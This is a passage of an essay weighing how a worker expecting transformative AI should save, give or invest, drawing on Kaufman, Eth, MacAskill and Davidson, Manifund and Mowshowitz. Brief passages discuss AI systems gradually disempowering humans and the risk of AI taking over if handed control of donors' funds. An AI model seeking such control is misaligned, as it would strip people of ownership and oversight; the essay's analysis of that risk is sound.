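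Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme. His model leaves out the risk of extinction, which would weaken the reason to save. It also gives all households the same wealth and beliefs. If few people share the engineer's timelines, her extra saving would move her ahead of others. She would still be far behind the rich, and a high λ would increase their advantage. At λ = 4, a household with half the average wealth gets at most one-sixteenth of the average share.

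### Trammell and Patel on inherited wealth

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel looked further ahead in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because when machines need people to use them, adding machines makes each one less valuable and each worker more valuable. This lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which limits inequality. Robots that can work without people would remove this limit. They would stay useful as their numbers grew, and nearly all income would eventually go to their owners.

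The richest 1% of American households already own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1%. Those poorer households hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is one of the worst assets for benefiting from automation. The fastest-growing AI companies may also stay private, which would keep most small investors out.

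Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a noticeable share of future wealth, for themselves or for a cause, to start accumulating capital as early as possible, try to invest in private AI companies, and take unusually large risks, even though "you will probably go bust". This is bad advice for someone who needs the money as runway, but they address it only to people who care how their wealth compares with other people's, and they accept that wages might still be very high in absolute terms. They don't say when this will happen, and they cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for full automation was just after 2100, so the urgency comes from the engineer's own timelines.

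The economist Brian Albrecht disputes the claim that labour's share of income will go to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he also challenges the conclusion that a global tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to contain inequality. Ben Thompson, who writes about technology companies, points out in *AI and the Human Condition* that people found new and valuable work after machines replaced most farm labour. If that happens again, the engineer's ability to work will keep much of its value, and she will have less need for extra savings.

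### Whether her savings would survive

Thompson also sees a contradiction in assuming that AI will be able to do everything while property law stays the same. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related objection in *Dos Capital*. He agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but asks why humans would still own the capital, or even be in control, once AIs and robots were multiplying without limit.

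Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that humans would stay in charge by default even if they owned everything at the start. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people might slowly lose influence to AI, summarised the reasoning in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. Rapid change would create new kinds of capital, and AIs would be better than people at recognising which were valuable. People who relied on their old investments would fall behind, and the human share of wealth would drop to roughly zero. An index fund would not solve this if it could not keep up with the new assets.

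Guive Assadi is more optimistic about property. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, he described property rights as a stable way for different parties to coordinate. AIs that owned property would have a reason to preserve the system. This might protect the engineer's savings from seizure, but they could still lose value as better forms of capital appeared.

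In a comment on L Rudolf L's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project listed other ways savings could end up lost or of little use. There might be a war, or a planned economy in which money matters little, or the leaders of an AI project might favour people they like over people with savings. He recommended discounting the value of savings by the chance of such outcomes.

Denkenberger's rule can take this into account. In the earlier example, X was 40% because the engineer would want savings in a normal world and in a quarter of the futures that AI transforms. If her property would survive in only half of that quarter, X falls to 30% and she would save $5,400 a year instead of $7,200.

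### Whether she would need them

Even if a worker's savings survive, AI might make so much available that she hardly needs them. L Rudolf L accepts that material comfort may not be the problem. He calculated that American billionaires' wealth would have to double about sixteen times before 1% of it could provide the equivalent of $500,000 to every person on Earth. If their wealth doubled every few months, that would take only a few years.

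Kokotajlo suggested that after AGI people might buy planets for the price of a house today. He asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they could not do with half of one. Other commenters thought money might keep its value for longer. One said people might be able to buy greater intelligence, better health or more energy, and another said twice the wealth might pay for twice as long a life.

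In a reply to L Rudolf L on the blog Astral Codex Ten, its author Scott Alexander considered how the gap between rich and poor might close. He thinks it "pretty likely" that governments would keep control and eventually tax large fortunes heavily, since voters would have little patience with immortal, unemployed plutocrats. In one example, investments grow a thousandfold in the first year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person with no savings who invested half of that income would have $25 million a year later. If the engineer had saved an extra $18,000 over a year before AGI, it would have become $18 million. Both people would be rich, and her extra saving would have earned her less than the other person made from half a year's basic income.

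That example assumes that small investors can earn the same returns as everyone else, which Trammell and Patel doubt. They agree that redistribution could become easier in a democracy, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But owners could move their capital to a country with lower taxes. A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay also thought Alexander relied too much on rich people staying generous towards strangers while AI transformed the culture around them.

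These arguments are weakest against saving for runway, because someone who loses her job in 2030 still has to pay rent that year, even if abundance arrives in 2035. They are much stronger against saving for a lasting position. If redistribution works, the engineer will not need one, and if a few owners take everything, a few hundred thousand dollars will not make her one of them. Kaufman's doubt that moderately higher savings would help in a bad future is persuasive if a few owners do take everything. It is less persuasive for someone who, unlike Kaufman, has lost her job and has only a few months' expenses in the bank.

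Other preparations, such as the flexibility that Denkenberger recommends, might protect the engineer better than the same effort spent on saving. If she spent $10,000 on training that got her back into work three months sooner, she would earn three times that amount before tax in those months at her current salary. Training helps in this way only while employers still hire people. L Rudolf L would put social connections ahead of money for anyone who isn't working on AI's effects, since friends and contacts may still help if political influence comes to matter more than wealth. Both kinds of preparation take time, but they leave more of her income free to save or give away.

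## The case for giving savings away now

Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise have begun giving away their savings. They had donated about half their income every year since 2014. In 2025 they gave $142,488, or 81% of their income, including $72,000 from their ordinary savings. Kaufman wrote that this seems to be a critical window for preventing a disaster with very powerful AI, and that they want to do what they can while they still can.

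### One household's record

Kaufman, in *Donations*, lists the couple's income and gifts for each year since 2008. The most recent years, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, look like this:

| Year | Income | Donations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $782,000 | $400,000 | 51% |
| 2022 | $369,000 | $183,000 | 50% |
| 2023 | $154,000 | $74,000 | 48% |
| 2024 | $154,000 | $80,000 | 52% |
| 2025 | $176,000 | $142,000 | 81% |

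They gave a record share in 2025, but only about a third as many dollars as in 2021, because Kaufman had left a big technology company for a non-profit in 2022.

The 81% leaves out salary he turned down. Kaufman (2025) explained in *Voluntary Salary Reduction* that he had thought the household was running down its savings, then found it was $9,000 richer after inflation than when he left Google two years earlier. He asked for a 10% pay cut and later raised it to 75%. His employer, SecureBio, kept $61,000 that year as a result. If that money counts as both income and a gift, the couple gave away about 86%. He has since gone back to full pay so he can choose where the money goes.

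Most of the 2025 money went to groups working on AI. The couple gave $50,156 each to the American Security Fund and the Secure AI Project, and divided the remaining $42,172 equally among three other AI organisations and a GiveWell fund, which received about 7% of the total. They also gave $14,000 each to the congressional campaigns of Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, which they did not count towards the 81%.

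While the couple drew down their ordinary savings, they paid $51,564 into retirement accounts, so their total savings fell by only about $20,000 before investment returns. Their net worth still rose 18% after inflation because the shares in those accounts went up. Kaufman now wants to stop the retirement contributions too. He expects to have given away all the couple's savings outside retirement accounts by 2028. He thinks they will still be able to donate more than half their income then, because childcare will cost much less.

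His safety margin is that the couple could have roughly $100,000 a year without working. Rental income provides $4,800 a month, and the rest would come from withdrawing 4% of their savings each year. In 2025 the family of five spent about $98,000, excluding tax, donations and saving, and $42,636 of that was for childcare. They could probably live much as they do now even if both lost their jobs, provided they kept their tenants.

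### How soon the danger would have to come

In 2024 Kaufman gave about a 10% chance that AI, war or some other major event would make everything "weird" by 2026. His estimate for 2028 is a 55% chance of substantial change, including a 10% chance of disaster.

A LessWrong commenter thought 10% was far too high and put the chance of Kaufman dying in a global catastrophe by mid-2028 below 1%. The commenter pointed out that a 10% chance would make AI about 95% of his risk of dying in those two years. Kaufman agreed, and thought the true share was slightly higher. They then compared how they would spread the risk of an AI catastrophe between 2026 and 2040. Their answers imply very different amounts of danger still ahead at each date:

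| Middle of the year | Risk still ahead, Kaufman | Risk still ahead, commenter |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 60% | 99% |
| 2030 | 20% | 95% |
| 2032 | 10% | 80% |
| 2035 | 5% | 40% |

Suppose a gift reduces all remaining risk by a fixed proportion. On Kaufman's figures, a dollar given in mid-2028 does 60% as much good as one given in mid-2026, so an investment would have to grow by two-thirds in those two years for waiting to do as much good as giving now. By 2030 it would have to grow fivefold. On the commenter's figures, it would have to grow by only 1% by 2028 and 5% by 2030, which is possible with a savings account. So two people who agree on the total risk could still disagree about whether to give now.

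Most projects also take time to have an effect, which strengthens the case for giving early under Kaufman's figures. If the delay is two years, a gift made in 2026 starts to help in 2028, when 60% of the danger is still ahead, while one made in 2028 starts to help in 2030, when only 20% is. The later gift does a third as much good, so the money would have to triple in two years to make up for waiting. Kaufman called his figures "very off the cuff", but the case for giving early depends heavily on them.

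### Why early gifts might compound

The fullest general argument for giving now is *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now rather than later*, a 2025 LessWrong post by Daniel Eth and a co-author. It addresses people who own shares in frontier AI companies and plan to donate some of them to reduce AI risk. The post advises them to sell and donate most of that portion immediately, even if they expect the shares to grow substantially faster than the market. Eth and his co-author gave this advice partly because they expected much more money for AI safety within a year or two. They also argued that gifts to young organisations can grow like an investment.

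Suppose a research group has ten people and doubles every year, so that it has eighty after three years. If a donor pays for an eleventh person now and the group keeps doubling, it will have eighty-eight. A donor who invested the same salary instead would need an eightfold return to hire eight extra people in the third year, and she might not find eight suitable people.

The comparison overstates the early donor's impact, because others have to pay most of those later salaries. It also assumes that growth continues. If a group doubles every year, a gift that makes it 10% larger puts it only about seven weeks ahead of where it would have been. If the group then stops growing because it runs out of managers or good candidates, the gift will have done little more than make it reach its final size seven weeks sooner.

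Giving early makes more sense if organisations cannot grow quickly once money arrives. The Forum post *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* points out that new organisations need time to work out what to do and whether anyone needs it. Kaufman found in his own work that expansion took time. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) also wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before a large foundation began funding it. He and Wise had given it $21,053 in 2012.

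Training new people can take several years as well, since today's junior researchers become the mentors of later ones. A commenter on Eth's post who makes small grants described a researcher who received £10,000 for six months of training. The researcher later produced what was then the third most upvoted research on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety. The engineer's yearly $12,000 would pay for roughly one such grant. But one success is weak evidence about the average grant, and larger funders now look for the same people. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, almost all of them that year, averaging about $7,200 each.

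Giving early also influences which organisations become prominent, and another commenter thought this was one of its most important effects. Groups that describe their work as AI safety can disagree about politics, leadership and how to speak to the public. This influence is valuable only if the donor chooses well. A different commenter was disappointed by the charities Eth recommended and doubted that two of them, METR and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, still had much effect.

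### Influence before AI becomes a major political issue

Eth thinks the argument is especially strong for money spent on influencing policy. Advocates need years to build relationships with policymakers and a reputation for being useful. A moderately serious AI accident could suddenly make new laws possible, and advocates who were already known and had proposals ready would be better able to shape them.

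Small legal successes can also grow. Eth's examples include Social Security, which began modestly, and the limited Civil Rights Act of 1957, which set precedents for the much stronger laws of 1964 and 1965. He hopes that CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, will expand similarly. However, many small laws and agencies never grow.

He gives two reasons why money might buy less influence later. If AI shares rise, opponents of regulation will also have more to spend, so a donor whose money grows tenfold may face opponents whose money has grown just as much. And once voters choose candidates partly on AI policy, politicians will have stronger reasons to follow public opinion, so donors will find it harder to persuade them. Relationships built earlier could still matter, because politicians would need experts to advise them on the details.

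Eth estimated that in 2025 total spending on AI safety was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that safety advocates spent about $10 million to influence American policy. Funding has grown quickly since then. Manifund's listed estimates for the main funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, and the 2026 total includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, that also covers other catastrophic risks.

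Political spending has risen too. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on races in the 2026 election cycle. This is not directly comparable with Eth's $10 million a year, which covered activities such as lobbying. But policy was his main example of an underfunded area, and it is less neglected now than when he wrote. The growth he predicted has probably made a dollar given today less valuable than one given in 2025. That growth does not show whether a dollar given in 2027 will be worth even less.

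The 2026 elections offer some evidence that influence is getting more expensive. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. (A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates.) The industry-backed network, Leading the Future, opposes strict regulation, while its rival, Public First, favours it. They spent $21.3 million of this for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. He lost. Kaufman and Wise's $14,000 was less than a thousandth of what the two networks spent on Bores.

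It is harder to tell whether money matters less now that more voters have heard of the issue. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. But they may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, and as of late October only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the Yale Youth Poll that spring, voters ranked AI near the bottom of thirty issues. If most voters still care more about other things, the period in which Eth expects donations to matter most may not be over.

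### Waiting a year to learn more

The main objection in the comments on Eth's post was that donors will be wiser in a year. One commenter regretted putting money into a donor-advised fund the year before, because they now thought the best opportunities were political groups, which such a fund cannot support. They considered this a substantial counterpoint to Eth's arguments, but did not think it outweighed them.

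The thread also includes an example with invented numbers. Suppose a donor's favourite project is X, and she values $1 for X now as much as $1.70 for X in a year. If she were certain to give to X, she should wait only if she expected a return above 70%. But she may find something much better within the year, so she might value $1.40 that she can give to anyone as much as $1.70 that she must give to X. In that case, she should wait if she expects a return above 40%.

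In this example, a donor whose index fund earns 7% should still give now. Learning would change her decision only if it made her money go about 59% further on average. A one-in-ten chance of finding something seven times as good would be just enough. A donor who expects an 80% return on lab equity should wait even without the benefit of learning. In this example, learning changes the decision only for donors who expect a return between 40% and 70%.

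Eth replied that people will be wiser next year mainly because of what they do in the meantime. Money spent now pays for projects that teach both the giver and other donors, especially in new areas where many people are still unsure. Another reply was that the commenter with the donor-advised fund had only postponed the choice. Choosing a recipient immediately might have forced that donor to discover the political opportunities a year earlier.

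*My 2025 donations (so far)* (Ngo, 2025) lists Richard Ngo's gifts, what he had learned from giving, and what he was now doing differently. But a donor can learn from giving without giving away everything. She may learn nearly as much from a first gift of $10,000 as from one of $100,000, and she can also learn from projects that other people fund.

The couple's own donations give the objection some support. In December 2024, Kaufman and Wise gave $80,000, 80% of it to the Horizon Institute. A year later, they gave Horizon nothing. If they had made their 2025 donations a year earlier, much of the money would probably have gone to Horizon instead of the groups they later preferred.

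A further reply concerned how much time new projects have left. One commenter thought donors would indeed learn more, but only once there was much less time to start anything. If a project takes a year to set up and transformative AI is five years away, it has four useful years. Waiting a year cuts that to three, so the donor needs a 33% return to make up for the loss. The invented example makes flexible money worth about 21% more than money tied to X, and applying that premium lowers the required return:

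| Years left | Return needed without learning | Return needed with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 24% |
| 3 | 100% | 65% |

The engineer guesses she has five years left. With learning included, she needs a return of only about 10%, not far above what an index fund might earn, so a slightly larger benefit from learning would justify waiting. A year later, with four years left, she would need 24%. Because the return she needs keeps rising, the prospect of learning should not keep justifying delay until it is too late, as one commenter worried it could. The assumption that $1 now is worth $1.70 in a year corresponds to about three and a half years left. Someone with timelines that short has much less reason to wait than the engineer.

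### Who can afford to do this

When a reader called the couple saints, Kaufman replied that they were living well, and that they could give so much because he had earned a lot in technology and they had bought a house before prices rose. People without those advantages reacted differently. One reader of the Forum's copy of his post, who had far smaller retirement savings, said that reading it caused slight anxiety and wondered whether to make a more solid retirement plan instead of trying to donate more. Another had recently front-loaded so many donations that very little was left in liquid assets, and could be in trouble after a few months without work even if the forecast that motivated the donations turned out to be right.

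Owners of valuable lab equity, whom Eth was addressing, can often afford to give more. Someone with $5 million in shares who sold them all and donated $3 million would still have $2 million before tax, and would no longer depend on one company for both salary and savings. Few seem to have taken this advice. Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares in April 2026, but *Most donors get risk wrong*, a post on the Forum, reports that buyers could not get as many as they wanted because staff chose to keep their shares. Employees who cannot sell yet, or whose shares are worth much less, should not count on that money when deciding how much of their other savings to give away.

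The engineer is in a weaker position than Kaufman or a rich shareholder. Withdrawing 4% of her $200,000 would give her $8,000 a year, compared with $100,000 for the couple. All her savings are in a retirement account, and Americans who withdraw from one early usually pay a penalty. Kaufman and Wise gave from ordinary savings, not their retirement accounts.

If she front-loaded five years of donations, she would give $60,000 now. If she lost her job after two years, she would have given $36,000 more than if she had kept to $12,000 a year. That difference would cover about seven months of expenses if she spends $60,000 a year. Bringing forward only next year's $12,000 would be much safer. If she lost her job at the end of this year, she would be short less than two and a half months' expenses, and she could decide about the following year's gift once she knew more.

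## The case for investing now and giving during an intelligence explosion

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought have argued for nearly the opposite of front-loading. They presented their early-stage research in a July 2026 Forethought podcast conversation, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They think a large donor who takes transformative AI seriously should invest most of the money now and spend it during the intelligence explosion. This donor might wait only a few years, whereas patient philanthropists hope to gain from a century or more of compound interest.

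### Why they would wait

MacAskill and Davidson expect such a donor's investments to grow very fast, plausibly by a factor of 10 to 100, because they think markets have not yet priced in what AI will do. For a hundredfold gain over five years, the investments would have to grow by a factor of about 2.5 every year.

With a tenfold return and s at 0.6, as in the first section's example, waiting does more good if a later dollar does more than a sixth as much good as one given today. With a hundredfold return, the threshold falls to a sixtieth. A commenter on Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, doubted that anyone can count on such returns, and wrote that people who could should compete with the trading firm Jane Street.

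MacAskill and Davidson also disagree that donors must spend everything before AGI arrives. If people survive and still make important decisions, money may influence those decisions. In October, MacAskill and Mia Taylor discussed on Forethought's podcast how donors might spend money even after superintelligence.

Suppose a donor expects AGI in 2029 and expects her investments to grow tenfold by 2031. If she treats AGI as a deadline for giving, she counts money left in 2031 as worthless. If she thinks there is a 50% chance the money will still be useful, each dollar she invests becomes five useful dollars on average. Investing then does more good than giving now if each useful dollar in 2031 does more than a fifth as much good as a dollar given today.

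Donors who invest now may find many uses for their money during an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Some of these decisions would concern AI-enabled autocracies, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. A donor who still has money then can respond to the problems that appear, instead of guessing in advance which ones will matter.

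Money might also buy more work during an intelligence explosion. A charity cannot simply double its output when its budget doubles, because it has to find, train and manage suitable staff. Suppose an AI policy group can find only twenty good researchers at $200,000 a year each, so it can use $4 million a year well. If a donor offers $40 million, most of the money will sit unspent or pay for people who do the job badly.

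MacAskill and Davidson think AI that fully substitutes for human workers would remove this limit. The group could then run more copies of a good AI researcher for as long as it could pay for the computing. Partial substitution would only raise the limit. If AI did 90% of the work and people did the rest, the same twenty people could support ten times as much research, but the group would have to hire more people to go beyond that.

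The podcast also discusses a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains". Once thinking becomes cheap, relative prices will change, and donors who adapt faster than large institutions can benefit. Suppose a thorough review of a drug's safety costs $1 million today and AI could do it equally well for $10,000. A government agency whose rules still require a human team will keep paying the old price or leave most drugs unreviewed. A donor could fund a hundred AI reviews for the price of one human review. The bargain would end when the agency changed its rules and began doing AI reviews itself.

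MacAskill and Davidson think the patent system would stop making sense in such a world. A patent usually gives an inventor a twenty-year monopoly so that she can recover the cost of her research. If AI makes research cheap, she needs less protection. If a century of progress takes only ten years, her monopoly will also last through two centuries' worth of progress.

MacAskill and Davidson suggest using the money for, among other things, "differential intellectual development", which means using AI researchers to speed up chosen fields. Donors could direct them towards information security, defences against biological threats, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI systems). They could also advance neglected fields that need no laboratory, such as population ethics, which deals with how to compare futures containing different numbers of people, and social choice theory,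 which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. MacAskill and Davidson also discuss how to avoid a world in which only a small elite has access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice.

### The limits they accept

MacAskill wants large donors to keep giving in the meantime. In a podcast passage quoted in Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, he distinguishes between ordinary donations, investment for later gifts, and spending now that lets a donor give more, and faster, at the crucial time. He thinks the last of these will often look best. For example, a foundation might pay its staff to practise supervising AI researchers, or work out how to approve a large grant within days.

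Value drift is another risk of waiting. A donor-advised fund only partly prevents it, because the donor still recommends which charity gets the money. MacAskill and Davidson discuss a stronger commitment, in which the donor irrevocably hands control to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. In the October episode, MacAskill and Taylor argued that wealthy donors should consider handing off much of their giving. But a constitution written in 2026 may fit the world of 2030 badly, and a donor who has given up control cannot correct it.

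Value drift would have to be severe to cancel the returns that proponents of investing first expect. If a group of donors' investments all grew tenfold but half of the donors never gave, the other half would still give five times as much as the whole group could have given at the start.

Other risks could reduce what the money achieves. New donors might fund the best projects first. After Anthropic's shares began trading, MacAskill told *The Sunday Times* to expect "a huge unlock of charitable money" over the next year, as the blogger nescio13 (2026) reports in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*. Spending too much could attract grifters or distort a field. A richer world might also offer donors worse opportunities.

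MacAskill worries about the whole argument because philanthropy may depend on learning from the real world one step at a time. A foundation makes grants, waits to see what they achieve, and then chooses better ones. A million AI analysts could read every report overnight, but they would still have to wait for the results of new grants.

If each yearly round of grants makes a foundation 30% more effective, one that starts three years before the intelligence explosion would enter it doing about 2.2 times as much good per dollar as one that starts on the day the explosion begins. That advantage is large, but smaller than a tenfold return on investment. The foundation might also gain most of it from modest grants while keeping the rest of its money invested. Slow learning is a much bigger problem for MacAskill and Davidson's argument if giving away $10 million does little to prepare a foundation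 for giving away $1 billion.

### How much to spend before 2030

In a draft Forethought shared with Manifund and a few others, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund replied in August 2026 that it should be more like 30–50%. For a donor with $1 billion set aside, MacAskill's estimate means giving about $15 million a year through 2029, and Manifund's means roughly $90–150 million a year. Manifund would still leave at least half the money for later, whereas Kaufman expects to have given away everything outside his retirement accounts by 2028.

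A simple model helps explain the gap. Suppose that doubling the spending in any period always adds the same amount of good. The best split then depends only on how much the donor's spending in each period matters:

| Share spent before 2030 | How much more the later period must matter |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | Equally |

These weights already include the chance that the donor can still give. If that chance is one half, the 5% figure requires the later period to matter 38 times as much as the earlier one when it arrives.

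In this model, the investment return does not affect the split between early and later spending. A tenfold return makes the later budget ten times larger under every plan, which adds the same amount of good to each. So a donor who accepts MacAskill's forecast of returns could still spend half the money before 2030. High returns favour waiting only if the value of extra money falls more slowly than the model assumes, as it might if AI labour removed the hiring limit. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether AI workers can replace people.

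The case also depends on when the intelligence explosion happens. A donor who plans to spend most of their money during the explosion, but only 5% before 2030, must expect most of the explosion to come in 2030 or later. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Someone who believes that forecast could agree with MacAskill that the explosion is the best time to give and still spend far more than 5% before 2030.

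MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually "offload" the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI". Besides objecting to the timing, Manifund says that waiting until AI is more powerful and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Manifund would rather spend while humans still have some power, and use AI for the many tasks it can already do.

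This objection is strongest for money meant to make AI safe. If donors cannot yet tell whether an AI is aligned, giving it control of a fortune would be a serious risk. If they can tell, researchers must already have solved much of the problem the money was meant to address. The objection is weaker for donors who want to influence how people use aligned AI, since that work would still need to be done.

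Manifund also thinks ordinary donations and preparatory spending are much the same. A grant to a young organisation pays for useful work and gives the organisation time to build trust among its staff and legitimacy with outsiders. The donor gets practice and can review what earlier grants achieved. Manifund doubts that going quickly from small gifts to huge ones works well, and cites the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott as the classic example, though it gives no evidence about how Scott's gifts turned out.

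Physical projects show most clearly why some work needs time. Carol N (2026) posted Manifund's reply on the Forum, where Denkenberger added two examples from his own field: growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wants the world to become more resilient well before AGI because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher close to its arrival. AI might design a better factory quickly, but somebody would still have to build it, and a crop trial takes at least as long as the plants need to grow. Population ethics research has no such delay, so a donor could more safely wait to fund it until AI can do the research.

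The two sides also disagree about how much donors can usefully spend today. MacAskill sees current opportunities "on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". Manifund thinks donors can find much more, including in elections. It expected spending on the 2026 American election to reach $20 billion, with probably a lot more in 2028. It thinks having wise leaders in government during the intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. It also suggests, less seriously, giving $100 million to its own regranting programme and buying Hampshire College, a small school in Massachusetts.

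The size of election spending shows that politics can absorb money, but not that another $100 million would produce wiser leaders. Alex Bores lost despite backing from supporters of AI regulation. Manifund has an interest in the answer, because it distributes donors' money. Its case for early spending is more convincing for organisations that need years to grow. It also argues that other donors' AI investments will grow, so waiting would shrink a donor's share of all giving.

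### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz was much blunter in *AI #181*, his newsletter of 13 August 2026, calling MacAskill's position "bonkers". He wrote that people who expect an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible on making it go well. By the time their investments pay off, he argued, they will be dead, humanity will have lost, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. In the last case, the moments when money could have made the most difference will have passed.

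If Mowshowitz is right, s is zero in the bad futures and v is very small in the good one. MacAskill and Davidson's argument depends on a future in between, in which the intelligence explosion is under way, people still control what happens, and good projects still lack money. Suppose a donor gives this future a 30% chance and assumes that money saved for any other future will do nothing. With a tenfold return, waiting does more good if a later dollar in that future does more than a third as much good as one given today. With a hundredfold return, the later dollar only has to do more than a thirtieth as much good.

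Mowshowitz must therefore think that this middle future is very unlikely, that money would do almost nothing in it, or that returns will be much lower. He gives no figures, but he could answer that the 30% chance is not fixed. Money spent on AI safety today might keep people in control long enough for the middle future to happen, so it might become less likely if every donor waited.

He also objects to investing in AI, because this may speed up the technology that donors are worried about. He does not object to people hedging across different futures, or to saving and investing for their own use.

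### Survival and the quality of the future

In the Forum comments, Denkenberger quoted Mowshowitz's reply and remarked that MacAskill hardly talks about risk in the podcast. Carol N suggested that this is because MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are enormously better than others. On this "narrow target" view, aiming for the best future is worth far more than preventing extinction, and it may be clearer how to influence the outcome once the intelligence explosion has begun.

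A small calculation shows how this changes a donor's priorities. Let the value of the future be the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future would then be, as a percentage of the best one possible. The last two columns show how much each improvement adds to the total, again as a percentage of the best possible future:

| Chance of survival | Quality if humanity survives | Gain from 1 point more survival | Gain from 1 point more quality |
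|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Someone who believes the top row should prefer to improve the future's quality unless a point of survival costs less than a ninth as much as a point of quality. On that row's numbers, eliminating all extinction risk would raise the total value only from 9% to 10%. For someone who believes the bottom row, a point of survival adds four times as much value as a point of quality. Carol N attributes the top row's reasoning to MacAskill, though the numbers here are only illustrations. Mowshowitz is much closer to the bottom row because he estimates the danger to be high.

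A higher chance of catastrophe can weaken the case for waiting in two ways. First, the donor is less likely to be able to use money she has saved. This effect is modest. With a tenfold return, if s falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the value a later dollar needs rises from 0.11 to 0.2 of a dollar today. The second effect is larger. If there is a lot of danger left to prevent, and money can help prevent it, a dollar given today does more good, which lowers v. Mowshowitz's urgency is therefore easier to justify by what early money can prevent than by the chance of losing the savings.

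Donors who care mainly about the quality of the future may still have reason to give before an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves argued in 2025 that people cannot always delegate the coming challenges to future AI systems. Their paper discusses challenges that arise early, opportunities that close early, and ways a few people might concentrate power or lock in their values. If a small group seized control in the first months of an intelligence explosion, a donor who had waited could be too late to improve the outcome, even if everyone survived.

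When a donor who shares MacAskill's priorities should give therefore depends on when people will make the decisions she wants to influence. She may do well to wait if they will settle the rules for owning resources in space only after AI makes large-scale expansion possible. But they may decide who controls the most powerful AI systems before then, in which case she would need to fund work on that question earlier.

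### What this means for an ordinary saver

MacAskill and Davidson say that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. The hiring limit helps explain why. A billionaire who funds AI safety may run out of good organisations to support, so that her last dollar this year does only a tenth as much good as her first. She should compare a later dollar with that last one. The engineer's $12,000 is too little to use up the good opportunities, so if she can find a project as good as the billionaire's first choice, she should compare a later dollar with the billionaire's first. With a tenfold return and s at 0.6, the billionaire should wait if a later dollar does more than a sixtieth as much good as the best dollar today, while the engineer should wait only if it does more than a sixth as much.

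A small donor keeps this advantage only if she finds something that larger donors have missed or cannot fund. If a foundation has already funded all the best projects, her money goes to the same remaining projects as a billionaire's last dollar. Small donors can still add something to political campaigns, for example, because American law limits how much each person may give directly to a candidate.

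The engineer would also need the exceptional returns that MacAskill and Davidson rely on, which an ordinary index fund would not provide. She could not easily set up an independent foundation to guard against value drift. A donor-advised fund is the closest substitute, but putting money into one would reduce her runway.

She can't work out from these arguments how much to put aside for herself, because MacAskill and Davidson are discussing money that donors already intend to give away, and Mowshowitz explicitly allows personal saving. She could keep $12,000 in an ordinary savings account in case she needs it for rent, and still donate it later if her job turns out to be safe. The money would be worth keeping as runway even if Mowshowitz is right that donations will do little good by then.

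## How short timelines change giving to global health and animal charities

If the engineer wants her $12,000 to go to global health or farmed animals instead of AI safety, short timelines affect which charities she should choose as well as when she should give. Effective altruists often call donors to these two causes neartermists. In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (2022), Tristan Cook argued that these donors should shift some money towards programmes that do good quickly.

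### Fast and slow programmes

Cook calls a programme fast if it helps at once and then stops. Cook's examples are pain relief medicine and paying people to eat fewer animal products, if they go back to their old diet afterwards. A slow programme keeps helping for years. Better schooling raises a child's earnings decades later, and an animal welfare law protects animals for as long as it stays in force. If transformative AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich, a slow programme does no further good, while a fast one has already delivered all its benefits.

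Cook thinks most of the best programmes donors know of are slow to produce benefits. Donors picked these programmes for their total benefit over many years, so they are unlikely to also be the ones that do the most good in their first year.

Suppose $12,000 buys either 1 unit of benefit a year for twenty years or 8 units at once. Let h be the chance, each year, that the stream of benefits ends. If the first year's benefit is certain, the slow programme is worth

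(1 − (1 − h)^20) / h

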